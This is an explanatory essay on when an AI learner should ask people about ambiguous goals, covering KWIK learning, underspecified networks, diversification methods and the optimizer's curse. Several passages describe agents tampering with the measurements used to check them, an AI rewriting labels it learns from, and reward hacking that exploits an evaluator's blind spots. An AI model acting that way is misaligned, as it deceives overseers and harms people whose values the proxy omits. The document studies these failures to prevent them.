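# Decision-relevant ambiguity: when an AI system should ask, if its hypotheses disagree on almost every new input

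## Learning from examples and asking when unsure

An AI system can learn a goal from examples instead of written instructions. People label pictures, rate outcomes or demonstrate a task, and the system searches for a hypothesis about the goal that fits these examples. Usually several hypotheses fit, and they conflict in situations the examples didn't cover. A cautious system can keep all of them and ask a person when they conflict. Machine learning researchers have studied this approach since the early 1990s, mostly for narrow jobs such as sorting images. It becomes much harder when the goal is as broad as what people want, because the hypotheses may conflict over nearly every new case, and nobody has time to answer that many questions. Decision-relevant ambiguity is the part of the conflict that would change which action is best.

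### The tank parable

In an old story from the field, the US Army wanted a neural network, a program that adjusts itself to fit examples, to spot tanks half hidden among trees. Researchers photographed a wood with and without tanks and trained the network to tell the two sets of pictures apart. It did well, even on photographs they had held back from training, but it failed completely on new pictures of the same wood. Eventually somebody noticed that the original tank pictures were taken on a sunny day and the empty ones on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect sunshine instead of tanks.

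The tank story is almost certainly untrue. *Detecting Tanks* (2015) reprints a 1992 version by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who themselves called the story a "legend". *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* compares many versions, which disagree about the decade, the army, the number of photographs and the weather. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered asking at a talk in the early 1960s whether the program had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, and the story probably began with that question. There is no sign that anyone ever showed the program had learned only this.

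The mechanism does occur, though, in a small network analysed in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026). The training data contain both a true rule, in which the label depends on whether two inputs differ, and a simpler clue that is only correlated with the label. When that correlation is as strong as possible, the clue always comes to dominate what the network learns.

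Treated as a parable, the tank story illustrates most of the terms needed here. A *hypothesis* is a possible account of what people want that gives an answer for every input. In this story the answer is a label, but elsewhere it may be a reward or an action. "Contains a tank" and "shows a bright day" are both hypotheses about the photographs. Both label every training photograph correctly, so they are *consistent hypotheses*. Learning theorists call the set of all consistent hypotheses the *version space*. The army meant tanks, so "contains a tank" is the *intended hypothesis*, but nothing in the photographs identifies it as the intended one.

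A learner can also give some hypotheses more weight than others. The *posterior weight* of a hypothesis is the probability the learner gives it after seeing the data. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to the hypothesis's starting weight multiplied by the probability of the observed labels if the hypothesis were true. Suppose the learner starts with three times as much weight on brightness as on tanks, since average brightness is far simpler to compute. Both hypotheses predict every label with certainty, so the ratio is still three to one after the last photograph, and would be after a million more from the same two days.

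The two hypotheses label a photograph of a tank under cloud differently, which makes it a *disputed input*. A *query* is a question the system asks a person to find out which label is right. If the person answers "tank", that single reply rules out the brightness hypothesis.

All this assumes that "contains a tank" was among the learner's hypotheses. The assumption that the learner's hypotheses include the intended one is called *realizability*. A learner whose hypotheses all concerned brightness could look at a picture of a tank under cloud, find no disagreement, and label the picture as empty woods without asking anyone.

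### Knowing what it knows

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, formalized asking as a game called KWIK learning, after the title's initials. They did so because an agent that acts on its best guess can get stuck. In their example, an agent looks for the lowest-cost of three routes. It takes the middle one, observes a cost of 13, and fits a formula to the costs seen so far. The formula predicts a cost of 14 for each of the other two routes, so the agent always takes the middle one and never learns that the top route's cost is 12. An agent that tracked which costs the data had determined would have noticed that the top route's cost was still unknown and tried that route.

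In the game, an adversary picks the true function from a set of hypotheses known to the learner, then picks the inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner must either give an answer or output ⊥, which means "I don't know". If any answer is more than a fixed distance ε from the truth, the learner loses the whole game, and the probability of losing must not exceed a fixed δ. After outputting ⊥, the learner sees the correct output or a noisy reading of it. It may output ⊥ only a limited number of times.

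When the list of hypotheses is finite and the replies contain no errors, a simple strategy works. For each input, the learner computes the answer that each remaining hypothesis gives. If the answers agree, it gives that answer. If they differ, it asks, then eliminates every hypothesis that the reply contradicts. Each question eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner eventually stops asking, though for some lists this takes a very large number of questions.

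Li and colleagues illustrate the strategy with a bar. One patron, the troublemaker, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights but doesn't know who is who. With three patrons, A, B and C, there are six hypotheses, one for each way of assigning the two roles. On the first night A and B come in. The two hypotheses in which C is the peacemaker predict a fight, and the other four predict none. So the learner asks, and learns that there was a fight, which leaves only those two hypotheses. If A and C come in on the second night, the learner can answer "no fight" without asking, although it still doesn't know whether A or B is the troublemaker. It has to ask again only when A or B comes in alone.

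The method is attractive because, as on the second night, the learner can be useful before it has found the right hypothesis, as long as the remaining hypotheses agree about the current input.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies risks from advanced AI, illustrated the same loop in a talk that became MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. Eight points lie on a plane, four marked plus and four marked minus. Taylor draws four different boundaries, each of which separates the pluses from the minuses. A ninth point falls on the plus side of some boundaries and the minus side of others, so the system asks a person to label it. The person marks it plus, and the system revises which boundaries it considers plausible.

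Four boundaries make a readable diagram, but many more would have fitted the eight points. Taylor was frank that the method has guarantees only for very simple families of hypotheses, and that realizability is hard to believe in when the truth concerns the actual universe and the hypotheses have to fit inside the learner. (Taylor hoped to get by with a weaker assumption, a "grain of truth", on which the learner's starting weights must not fall too far below the right ones.)

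The rule of asking where the surviving hypotheses disagree is still in use. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) describes a family of learners that query only such points. The learner in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) predicts when all its surviving hypotheses agree and abstains when they do not. That paper also covers the case where labels can be wrong, which the bar example leaves out. One contrary reply then doesn't disprove a hypothesis, so the learner drops a hypothesis only after it has made many mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the idea to systems that act. Its agent asks a *mentor*, a person who shows it the right action, whenever its situation is too unlike the ones it has already asked about.

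### Asking only when necessary

MIRI was interested in systems far more capable than an image classifier. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 survey by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, lists this problem first of eight and calls it inductive ambiguity identification. In its version of the tank parable, the training examples show Soviet tanks in sunshine and American tanks under cloud. The researchers wanted a classifier that could recognise that it had no examples of Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and ask. It should find such gaps automatically while "querying the user only when necessary".

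Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that, after some period of learning, would make no significant mistakes, because in the settings they had in mind one mistake could be a catastrophe. Much existing work did not meet this standard. Conformal prediction, an established technique, outputs a set of labels that contains the right one about 95% of the time, but the remaining 5% could include the catastrophe. Bayesian classifiers can become uncertain in the right places, but only if somebody has given them the right variables, such as one for how much the light level matters. Much of active learning, in which the system picks the examples it wants people to label, assumes that future inputs will resemble the training data. That assumption would fail if, for example, the Soviets heard about a tank classifier and started disguising their tanks. KWIK learning doesn't need this assumption, because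 it allows an adversary to choose the inputs. But Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient KWIK methods only for small finite sets of hypotheses and for simple linear ones, and those methods still needed realizability.

They did not define "necessary". A KWIK learner in effect treats asking as necessary whenever two surviving hypotheses differ, and there is reason to think this is a poor reading of the word.

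Yudkowsky (2015), in *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, had already used the tanks to show how a system can ask questions that only refine the wrong concept. Brightness is the simplest pattern in the photographs, so a system would probably learn it first. If it then asks questions to refine that pattern, it may show the user random pixels at intermediate levels of brightness. The user, who doesn't know what the system is testing, answers "not a tank" each time, and the system concludes that only very sunny pictures count. The KWIK rule allows these questions, because two brightness hypotheses with different cut-offs disagree about each input. But the answers only help the system locate the boundary of a single concept. Yudkowsky wanted a system that notices when two different concepts fit the data and checks which one the user meant. He also gives a more everyday example, in which a strawberry,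 an apple and a cherry, all red, are positive examples and a yellow carrot is a negative one. The teacher may mean red fruits or red objects, and questions about shades of red won't reveal which.

Yudkowsky had only sketches of a method, such as blocking the concept that the system has already learned and seeing whether it can learn a different one from the same data. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that the difficulty was one of inference. In a comment preserved with *inductive ambiguity*, an archived copy of Yudkowsky's Arbital page, Christiano suggested that a moderately sophisticated system could predict what a person would say when faced with the two candidate classifications. On this view, the hard part is building a system that is motivated to respect people's preferences about when it should ask.

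A system learning to classify photographs can at worst bore its user with questions or classify badly. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) considers a riskier case, in which the examples are outcomes and the labels record how good they are. Suppose the training data contain happy people, rated high, and people suffering pointlessly, rated low. The simplest pattern may be that human-shaped things that say they are happy are valuable, and a powerful system could satisfy that by building animatronic dolls. Most people would not think to include such dolls in the data with a low rating, so the system itself has to find the features that never varied across its examples and ask about them.

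Soares then describes a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second week asking about differences in elevation. It asks whether brains are necessary only "long after the programmers lost interest". This order is absurd to a person but hard to fault on the data alone, because examples that contain no information about wind, elevation or brains leave all three equally open. A system that asks about every disagreement has no grounds for putting brains first, and it may never reach them if the list of untested features is long enough.

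Soares left open the problem of finding the features on which a data set gives little information. Robotics researchers have since made some progress. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) presents a statistical test for features that a person's demonstrations left weakly supervised. The robot then names those features and requests new demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot offers the person two options that differ along the neglected feature, such as how far it keeps from a human. Soares thought that a system with a good enough model of people might already have the evidence to work out that they care more about brains than about breezes. He wrote that the difficulty would be designing it to use that information in the right way.

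Three remedies aim to avoid the questions about wind while keeping the one about brains. The system can ask only when the answer could change its choice of action, so it wouldn't ask about wind unless a plan it was considering depended on the wind. It can ask about rules and features instead of single cases, so that one reply, such as "wind never matters", settles many inputs at once. Or it can consider only the hypotheses with high enough posterior weight, called the *plausible set*, so that a far-fetched theory about elevation never prompts a question.

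## How widely hypotheses that fit the same data disagree

The more often hypotheses that fit the same data disagree about a new input, the more the three remedies are needed. In some sets of hypotheses, those that fit the data disagree on every new input, while in others a few dozen labels are enough to remove all disagreement.

### A table with a million entries

Suppose each input is a list of 20 bits, which could stand for 20 yes/no facts about a situation. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible inputs. Each hypothesis is a table that assigns yes or no to every possible input, and the hypotheses include every such table.

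Suppose a person labels 1,000 different inputs. A consistent table must match those 1,000 entries, but its other 1,047,576 entries can be anything. For any unlabelled input, each consistent table with a "yes" there can be paired with one that has a "no" there and is otherwise identical, so the consistent tables split exactly in half. A learner that asks whenever its hypotheses disagree therefore has to ask about every new input it meets.

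Each reply rules out half the remaining tables, but it settles only one input and leaves the other unanswered inputs at fifty-fifty. A person who answered one question a second, without sleeping, would need twelve days to fill in the table. With 30-bit inputs instead of 20-bit ones, it would take 34 years.

### A reward with a hundred features

A learner like that can't generalise at all, so nobody would build one on purpose. More realistic hypotheses connect one input to another. Suppose an outcome has 100 numerical features and its reward is a weighted sum of them, r(x) = w·x, where w is a list of 100 unknown weights. Each choice of w is a hypothesis. A person gives the exact rewards of 20 outcomes whose feature vectors are linearly independent.

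Suppose an outcome's reward is a weighted sum of its two features, and the only label gives the outcome (1, 1) a reward of 5. The two weights must then add up to 5, so the outcome (2, 2) must have a reward of 10. But the reward of (1, 0) is the first weight, which can be any number as long as the second weight makes up the difference.

With 100 features, any new outcome x splits into a part p, which is a combination of the labelled outcomes, and a remainder q at right angles to all of them. The labels fix the reward of p. But adding t times q to the weights changes the reward of x by t|q|² without changing any of the 20 labelled rewards. Since t can be any number, so can the reward of x, unless q is zero. For an outcome picked at random, q is almost never zero, so the consistent hypotheses again disagree about nearly every new input, this time with no limit on how much.

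A learner with a prior over the weights can measure its uncertainty more precisely. Suppose the prior treats each weight as an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Before any labels arrive, the variance of the reward of x is |x|². After 20 labels, it is |q|². The labels have fixed 20 of the 100 directions in which the weights could vary, so for a random x, |q|² is on average 80% of |x|². The standard deviation has therefore fallen by only about 11%.

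Unlike the table, though, the linear reward has replies that add up. Each label on an outcome outside the span of the earlier ones fixes one more direction, and after 100 such labels the learner knows every weight. After 99 labels nearly every new outcome is still a disputed input, and one more reply settles them all. So the share of inputs under dispute says little by itself about how many questions it takes to resolve them. (Learning theorists relate the two through a quantity called the disagreement coefficient.)

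### What shrinks the disagreement

Now suppose that only 3 of the 100 features matter, and that the learner knows this but doesn't know which three. There are 161,700 possible triples, and the learner can test each one by checking whether any three weights on those features reproduce all 20 rewards. Three weights can rarely satisfy 20 equations, so if the features vary independently, every wrong triple will almost certainly fail. The 20 labels, which previously left 80% of the variance, now leave none. The learner needs more labels if they contain small errors or if it uses a faster method than trying every triple, but a few dozen can still be enough.

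This works only if the features vary independently in the labelled examples. If two features always move together, as tanks and sunshine did in the parable, the labels can't show which matters. Still, this is a much smaller problem than the million-entry table, because only a few hypotheses are left and one well-chosen query can distinguish between them.

Explaining the labels to the learner also reduces disagreement. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) compared ten models trained on the same dataset in different ways. Models that also learned from the reasons behind the labels made consistent predictions on test data, while models trained on labels alone became consistent only with large datasets.

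The weight on each hypothesis also matters more than whether the hypotheses disagree. In the earlier example of tables of 20-bit inputs, the learner could instead put 99% of its starting weight on 40 simple rules, two for each bit: the answer is the same as that bit, or the answer is its opposite. It would spread the other 1% evenly over all the tables. If the person means "the same as bit 7" and labels 1,000 random inputs, that rule will fit every label and the other simple rules almost certainly won't. The tables that fit the labels will still split evenly on every unlabelled input, but together they will hold less than one part in 10^300 of the posterior weight.

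A KWIK learner would still ask about all 1,047,576 of those inputs, because consistent hypotheses disagree on each one. A learner that asked only when at least 1% of its posterior weight was on the minority answer would ask about none of them, but it would miss the exception if the person had meant "the same as bit 7, except in one rare case". Starting weights that favour simple hypotheses therefore save questions, but they rely on the intended hypothesis being simple.

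Hypotheses can also agree on a label while disagreeing on a value. If one linear reward gives an outcome 3 points and another gives it 9, both label it good, and they may rank it the same way against the alternatives. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward heads, small modules that score a response, on the same preference data and on top of the same frozen language model. The variance of the ten scores for one response ranged from 3 to 14 and averaged more than 4, which means a typical spread of about two points. Preference data records only which of two responses people prefer, so two heads could rank every pair alike and still give scores that differ by a constant. We can't tell from the variances alone how often the heads would have picked different responses.

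### What trained networks do

Nobody can list all the neural networks that fit a dataset, but researchers can train the same network many times, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the initial weights and the order of the examples. Each run gives one hypothesis that fits the data about as well as the others.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained Google's language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top. On new examples from the same source as the training data, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

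McCoy and colleagues then tried sentences designed to catch networks that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies anything made up of the same words. This fails when the subject and object swap places, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs, the networks' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. On a similar kind of sentence, with a phrase like "behind the manager" added, it ranged from 4% to 76%. No one could have predicted from the ordinary test scores which networks would do well on these sentences.

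The networks disagreed much more on some kinds of sentence than on others. When the shortcut happened to give the right answer, nearly all the networks got nearly all the sentences right. On several other kinds of sentence, such as passives, all of them did almost equally badly. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts a later finding that the 100 networks fall into two groups, one that uses syntax and one that treats a sentence more like a bag of words. The two groups lie in separate basins of the training landscape. So the hundred networks may amount to two main hypotheses with many small variations, which would leave a person far fewer questions to answer.

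Even on the familiar examples, how often a system would ask depends on how it counts disagreement. Any two of the networks gave the same label 93.1% of the time, so a system that kept just two of them would ask about roughly 7% of inputs. But of the 9,815 examples, all 100 networks were right about 6,526 and all were wrong about 526. At least one network differed from the rest on the remaining 28%, so a system that kept all 100 and required unanimity would have to ask about those too.

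D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same pattern in many other systems. They call a training process *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do equally well on data like the training data. They compare this to a system with more unknowns than equations, like the linear reward above. Their simple example is an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, the growth rate of cases depends on how easily the disease spreads and how long people stay infectious. The early data determine the growth rate but not these two quantities, so models that match the data perfectly can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

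D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier trained on more data. They compared the copies on ordinary test photographs from ImageNet, the dataset used in training, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual places and positions. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 24.5% of ImageNet photographs of objects that also appear in ObjectNet, and on 50.9% of ObjectNet photographs. For BiT the figures were 9.4% and 25.3%, so its copies disagreed about half as often as ResNet-50's on the unfamiliar photographs.

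Ten copies of a program that detects eye disease behaved similarly on pictures from the four types of camera in the training data. On a type they had not seen, two of the copies differed noticeably in how confident they were in their diagnoses. All these figures probably underestimate how far hypotheses that fit the same data can disagree because, as D'Amour and colleagues point out, changing the seed samples only a small part of those hypotheses.

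BERT and ResNet-50 are old and small by current standards, and newer measurements are mixed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested whether networks that learn addition can handle longer numbers than they trained on. For some network sizes, the runs split into one cluster that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, depending on the seed. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tested whether a seed that does well on one test set also does well on another, measured by how often one can prove that small changes to a picture won't change its label. The correlation between test sets was at least 96.6% for handwritten digits, but fell as low as 31.1% for images of frost on Mars. So picking the copy that tests best is not a reliable way to eliminate the other hypotheses.

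By contrast, *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared language models trained with three different seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena, under 96 training set-ups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median accuracy gap between the best and worst seed was only 0.02, and 90% of the gaps were no larger than 0.16. Large gaps tended to appear where the models did poorly. However, two models with the same accuracy can be wrong about different sentences. Averages can also hide differences between groups of inputs. Models that do better on familiar data usually do better on new data too, but *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* describes groups of similar unfamiliar inputs on which this pattern does not hold.

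*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes a rule of thumb, the generalization disagreement equality, for roughly predicting how often models disagree. It holds that two independently trained copies of a model should disagree about as often as a single copy is wrong. If so, disagreements should become rarer as models become more accurate. In the results for BERT, ResNet-50 and BiT, however, pairs of copies disagreed only about 40% to 70% as often as they erred.

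The gap arises because networks also make the same mistakes. On ObjectNet, two copies of ResNet-50 agreed on 49.1% of the photographs but were right about only 25.9%, so they must have shared a wrong label on at least 23%. A system that asks only when its hypotheses disagree would ask about none of those. Combining different models doesn't help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models choose the same wrong answer much more often than they would by chance, and that more accurate models do so more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, yet at least one of the models had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. An answer that only one model gave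 was often worth considering there, so a system shouldn't ignore hypotheses just because few models support them.

### Training models to disagree on purpose

Retraining with different random seeds can miss an important hypothesis, because every run may learn the same easy feature. The LessWrong post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes a language model trained to tell computer code from prose on data where all the code was in Spanish and all the prose in English. Tests on English code and Spanish prose showed that it had learned to tell the languages apart instead. If every copy does this, the copies will agree about English code, so comparing them won't reveal that there was a question to ask.

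Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, looked for the missing hypotheses directly. Their method, DivDis, needs some unlabelled examples of the new situations as well as the labelled training data. In their running example, every cow in the labelled photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand, so a classifier can get them all right by looking at either the animal or the ground. The unlabelled photographs include some cows in the desert.

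DivDis trains one network with several output heads, each representing a hypothesis. All the heads must label the training photographs correctly. Training also reduces the *mutual information* between each pair of heads on the unlabelled photographs, a measure of how much one head's answers reveal about the other's. One head can then end up relying on the animal and another on the ground. Rewarding the heads just for giving different answers would not ensure that they use different features, because one head could rely on the same feature as another and give the opposite answer on every new photograph.

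The system then ranks the unlabelled photographs by how much the heads' predictions differ, asks a person to label the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most right. Labelling one photograph of a cow in the desert is enough to choose between an animal detector and a grass detector.

Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds. In the training pictures, every water bird appeared over water and every land bird over land. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. An ordinary pair of separately trained networks scored 34.8%. Letting a person choose the better of the two raised the score only to 36.0%, because both had learned much the same thing. DivDis scored 82.4%. On tests of this kind, it did better with 4 labels from the new situation than two other methods did with 128.

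Those numbers are encouraging, but there were few questions partly because there were few hypotheses. DivDis usually had two heads, and it treats two hypotheses as the same if they agree on every photograph in the unlabelled sample. This is reasonable if the sample resembles the inputs the system will get later. But DivDis can't detect a difference that never appears in the sample, or find the intended hypothesis if none of the heads has learned it.

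Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford before moving to the company Aligned AI, approaches the same problem through *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept to situations where the features that used to identify it no longer occur together. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, he observes that some concepts have one obvious extension and others have several. The old idea of temperature, for instance, split into a quantity in physics and the way heat feels.

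Armstrong's simplest example is a picture with one handwritten digit above another. In training, both digits are zeros or both are ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper-left curve of either zero would also distinguish the pictures, as would hundreds of other fragments. Unlabelled pictures show which of these features matter. If some have a zero above a one, the top and bottom digits differ, and the system needs to know which one people meant. As long as the curves of each zero stay together, the system doesn't need to ask about them separately. Hundreds of hypotheses may therefore fit the training data but fall into only two groups on the inputs the system actually meets.

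*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a training method. Its central quantity is the *mix rate*, the probability that the candidate concepts disagree about an input from the new situation. If one photograph in ten has a bird over the wrong background, the mix rate for "water bird" and "water in the background" is 0.1.

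With two heads and yes/no labels, ACE trains both heads to fit the labelled data. It then finds the unlabelled inputs on which the first head most strongly predicts no and the second yes, and those on which they most strongly predict the reverse. It trains the heads to disagree more confidently on only the top few inputs of each kind, with the number set by an assumed minimum for the mix rate. It doesn't train them to disagree on the rest. The share of inputs it picks grows from zero during training, so small accidental differences between the heads can develop into two distinct concepts.

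When the mix rate is low, ACE does not force its heads to disagree on most inputs, because real concepts overlap. A photograph of a duck on a lake shows both a water bird and a water background. If training forced two heads to disagree about it, one would have to give an answer that neither concept gives. That head would represent an artificial hypothesis, and people would have to answer questions about disagreements that training had created. D-BAT, an earlier method introduced in *Agree to Disagree* (2022), makes its models disagree as much as possible on unfamiliar data. Daniels and colleagues show that its objective favours the right pair of concepts only if they disagree everywhere, which is a mix rate of 1. The DivDis objective does so only if the concepts are statistically independent, which typically means a mix rate of 0.5. The ACE objective does so whenever the assumed minimum mix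 rate is no higher than the true one.

Tests on six datasets, with mix rates from 0.1 to 1, mostly bore this out. DivDis did best at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1. ACE with an assumed minimum of 0.1 beat the other methods when the true rate was 0.1. With a minimum of 0.5, it beat them at 0.5 and above but did poorly below that. So someone still has to guess how often the concepts disagree. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising the assumed minimum until the fit to held-out data gets noticeably worse, though they admit their threshold is rather ad hoc. They also found that heads can learn to disagree using unrelated features while still fitting the labels.

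ACE was also tested on a problem closer to AI safety, in which an agent may tamper with the measurements meant to show whether it did its job. In the trusted training data, the measurements look good exactly when the outcome is good, and ACE has to separate the two. It did better than DivDis but worse than a technique that looks for evidence of tampering.

Both DivDis and ACE need unlabelled examples in which features that matched in the training data no longer match. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a method that doesn't need a separate set of such examples, but for an AI system that acts, the harder cases may not exist yet. In another of Armstrong's examples, an AI learns from pictures of smiling faces with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling faces with the word "sad". The expression and the word match in every picture until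 the AI becomes able to change the text and produces unsmiling faces marked "happy".

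## Why optimization leads agents to disputed inputs

In Armstrong's example, unsmiling faces marked "happy" would be rare in any natural collection of pictures, but the AI encounters them because it creates them. Unlike a classifier's inputs, an agent's inputs depend partly on its own choices, so disputes that are rare in random situations can be common in the ones it brings about. Optimization makes this worse because an agent that picks the plan with the highest score tends to pick one whose score is too high, and the largest errors are likely to be where the data did not determine the reward.

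### Searching through more plans

Suppose an agent generates plans at random, scores each one with a single hypothesis and carries out the one with the highest score. Suppose also that one plan in 10,000 is disputed, and that the agent's hypothesis rates every disputed plan above every ordinary one. If the agent generates n plans, the chance that it carries out a disputed one is 1 − 0.9999^n. That is about 0.1% for 10 plans, 63% for 10,000 and over 99.99% for 100,000.

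The plans are equally trustworthy in all three cases, and only the amount of search differs. If the agent asks a person whenever its winning plan is disputed, it asks about one decision in a thousand after searching 10 plans, and about nearly every decision after searching 100,000. It may also have to ask several times per decision, because a batch of 100,000 plans contains about ten disputed ones. If the person rejects the top one and the agent learns nothing about the others from the reply, it has to ask about each in turn.

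The example assumes that disputed plans look good to the agent. If the agent's hypothesis rated them all below the ordinary plans, no amount of search would select them. But only some of them need to look good. If half do, a search of 100,000 plans still ends at a disputed one 99.3% of the time.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the statistical effect involved here. An analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen option's estimate is too high on average.

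*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the option with the highest estimate, the winner, is not underestimated on average. The winner's error is its estimate minus its true value. The truly best option is worth at least as much as the winner, and its estimate is no higher than the winner's, so its error can't be greater than the winner's. Since the best option's error averages zero, the winner's error must average zero or more.

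If all the options are equally good and the errors in their ratings are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the top-rated of three is overrated by 0.85 on average, and the top-rated of ten by about 1.5. This average keeps growing slowly as options are added. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives 3.2 for a thousand options and 4.9 for a million.

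This does no harm when the options are equally good, because it doesn't matter which one is chosen. When their true values differ, the effect shrinks. With three options whose values lie one standard deviation apart, the best one is chosen 73% of the time and the chosen option is overrated by 0.54 standard deviations. (Smith and Winkler first printed 0.22 because of a faulty simulation, and corrected it in 2007.) Errors that all the options share also matter less. For example, two plans for developing an oil field may rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, both plans look too good, but the choice between them may well stay the same.

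The optimizer's curse leads to bad choices when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Suppose an ordinary plan has an estimated value of 4, with an error of standard deviation 1, and a disputed plan has an estimated value of 6, with an error of standard deviation 3. An agent that compares the raw estimates takes the disputed plan. Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior. If the true values of plans have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, Bayes' rule shrinks the 4 to 2 and the 6 to 0.6, so the agent takes the ordinary plan. An agent that always chose this way would, on average, get the value it expected.

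The remedy needs a correct prior and correct error sizes, and Ben-Haim asks where these would come from. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, adds that if either is badly wrong somewhere, a search over a very wide space of plans will tend to find that place.

### Directions the data never constrained

Suppose, for example, that the reward is linear and two features are equal in every labelled outcome, so the labels determine only the sum of their weights, which is 2. The true weights are (1, 1), but the learner has settled on (3, −1), which fits the labels equally well.

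Suppose an agent can now change the two features separately and move up to 10 units from zero. It moves in the direction of its own weights, to about (9.5, −3.2), where it expects a reward of 31.6 and gets 6.3. Raising both features equally would have given a reward of 14.1. The labels did constrain the reward in that direction, but the agent chose another because the learner's arbitrary guess about the difference between the features led it to expect more reward there.

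Averaging the hypotheses helps only partly. If the learner treats the two features alike, the average is (1, 1), and the agent keeps the features equal as long as both are equally easy to change. But if it has a fixed amount of resources and one feature takes half as much to raise as the other, it will put everything into the easier one, and that outcome is disputed too.

The earlier example with 100 features and 20 labels shows how much an agent can lose this way. Suppose the learner fills in the 80 directions that the labels left open with a random draw from its prior, and the agent takes a step of length 1 in the direction that looks best. It expects to gain about 10 but gains about 2 on average, because four fifths of its estimate is random. A step confined to the 20 known directions would gain about 4.5, and an agent that knew all the weights could gain 10.

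A small error in the proxy reward can be enough to misdirect an agent. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent has to pass through an intermediate state to get to a valuable but hard-to-reach goal. If the proxy reward gives even a little credit for the intermediate state, the policy that maximizes that reward stays there and never tries for the goal.

### Rewards that leave something out

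Sometimes a designer leaves a feature out of the reward, as when nobody thinks to mention lava. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this is harmful. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, but the proxy reward includes only J < L of them. People's utility rises with each of the L attributes, and the proxy rises with each of the J it includes. The attributes compete for limited resources, so once those run out, raising one means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The agent optimizes until the proxy reaches its maximum.

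If the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the agent's objective is at its minimum. If one were higher, the agent could lower it and use the resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

That floor may be tolerable. But the main theorem shows that for any level of utility, however low, if even one omitted attribute has a low enough floor, the agent will eventually push utility below that level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. The theorem requires, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when each further gain in an attribute is worth less to people or requires giving up more of the other attributes.

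Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Suppose the first two start at 2 and the last two at 6, for a total of 16, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. As the system raises these, the total can climb to 20, with all four at 5, and someone who checked at that point would think it was going well. But the system can still increase the proxy, so it continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each. If no attribute can go below zero, diversity and well-being are then at zero and the total is about 14.1, less than at the start.

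The theorem depends heavily on attributes competing for resources and on an agent that never stops. An attribute that improves along with the ones in the proxy would be safe, and so would one that can't fall very far. Still, the model shows why the agent's hypotheses matter. If the recommender also kept a hypothesis that valued diversity, the two hypotheses would diverge as diversity fell, and the system could ask. If all its hypotheses left diversity out, they would not diverge over the loss. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly describes stronger optimization as forcing a language model into the "null space" of its evaluator, where changes that matter to people don't affect the score.

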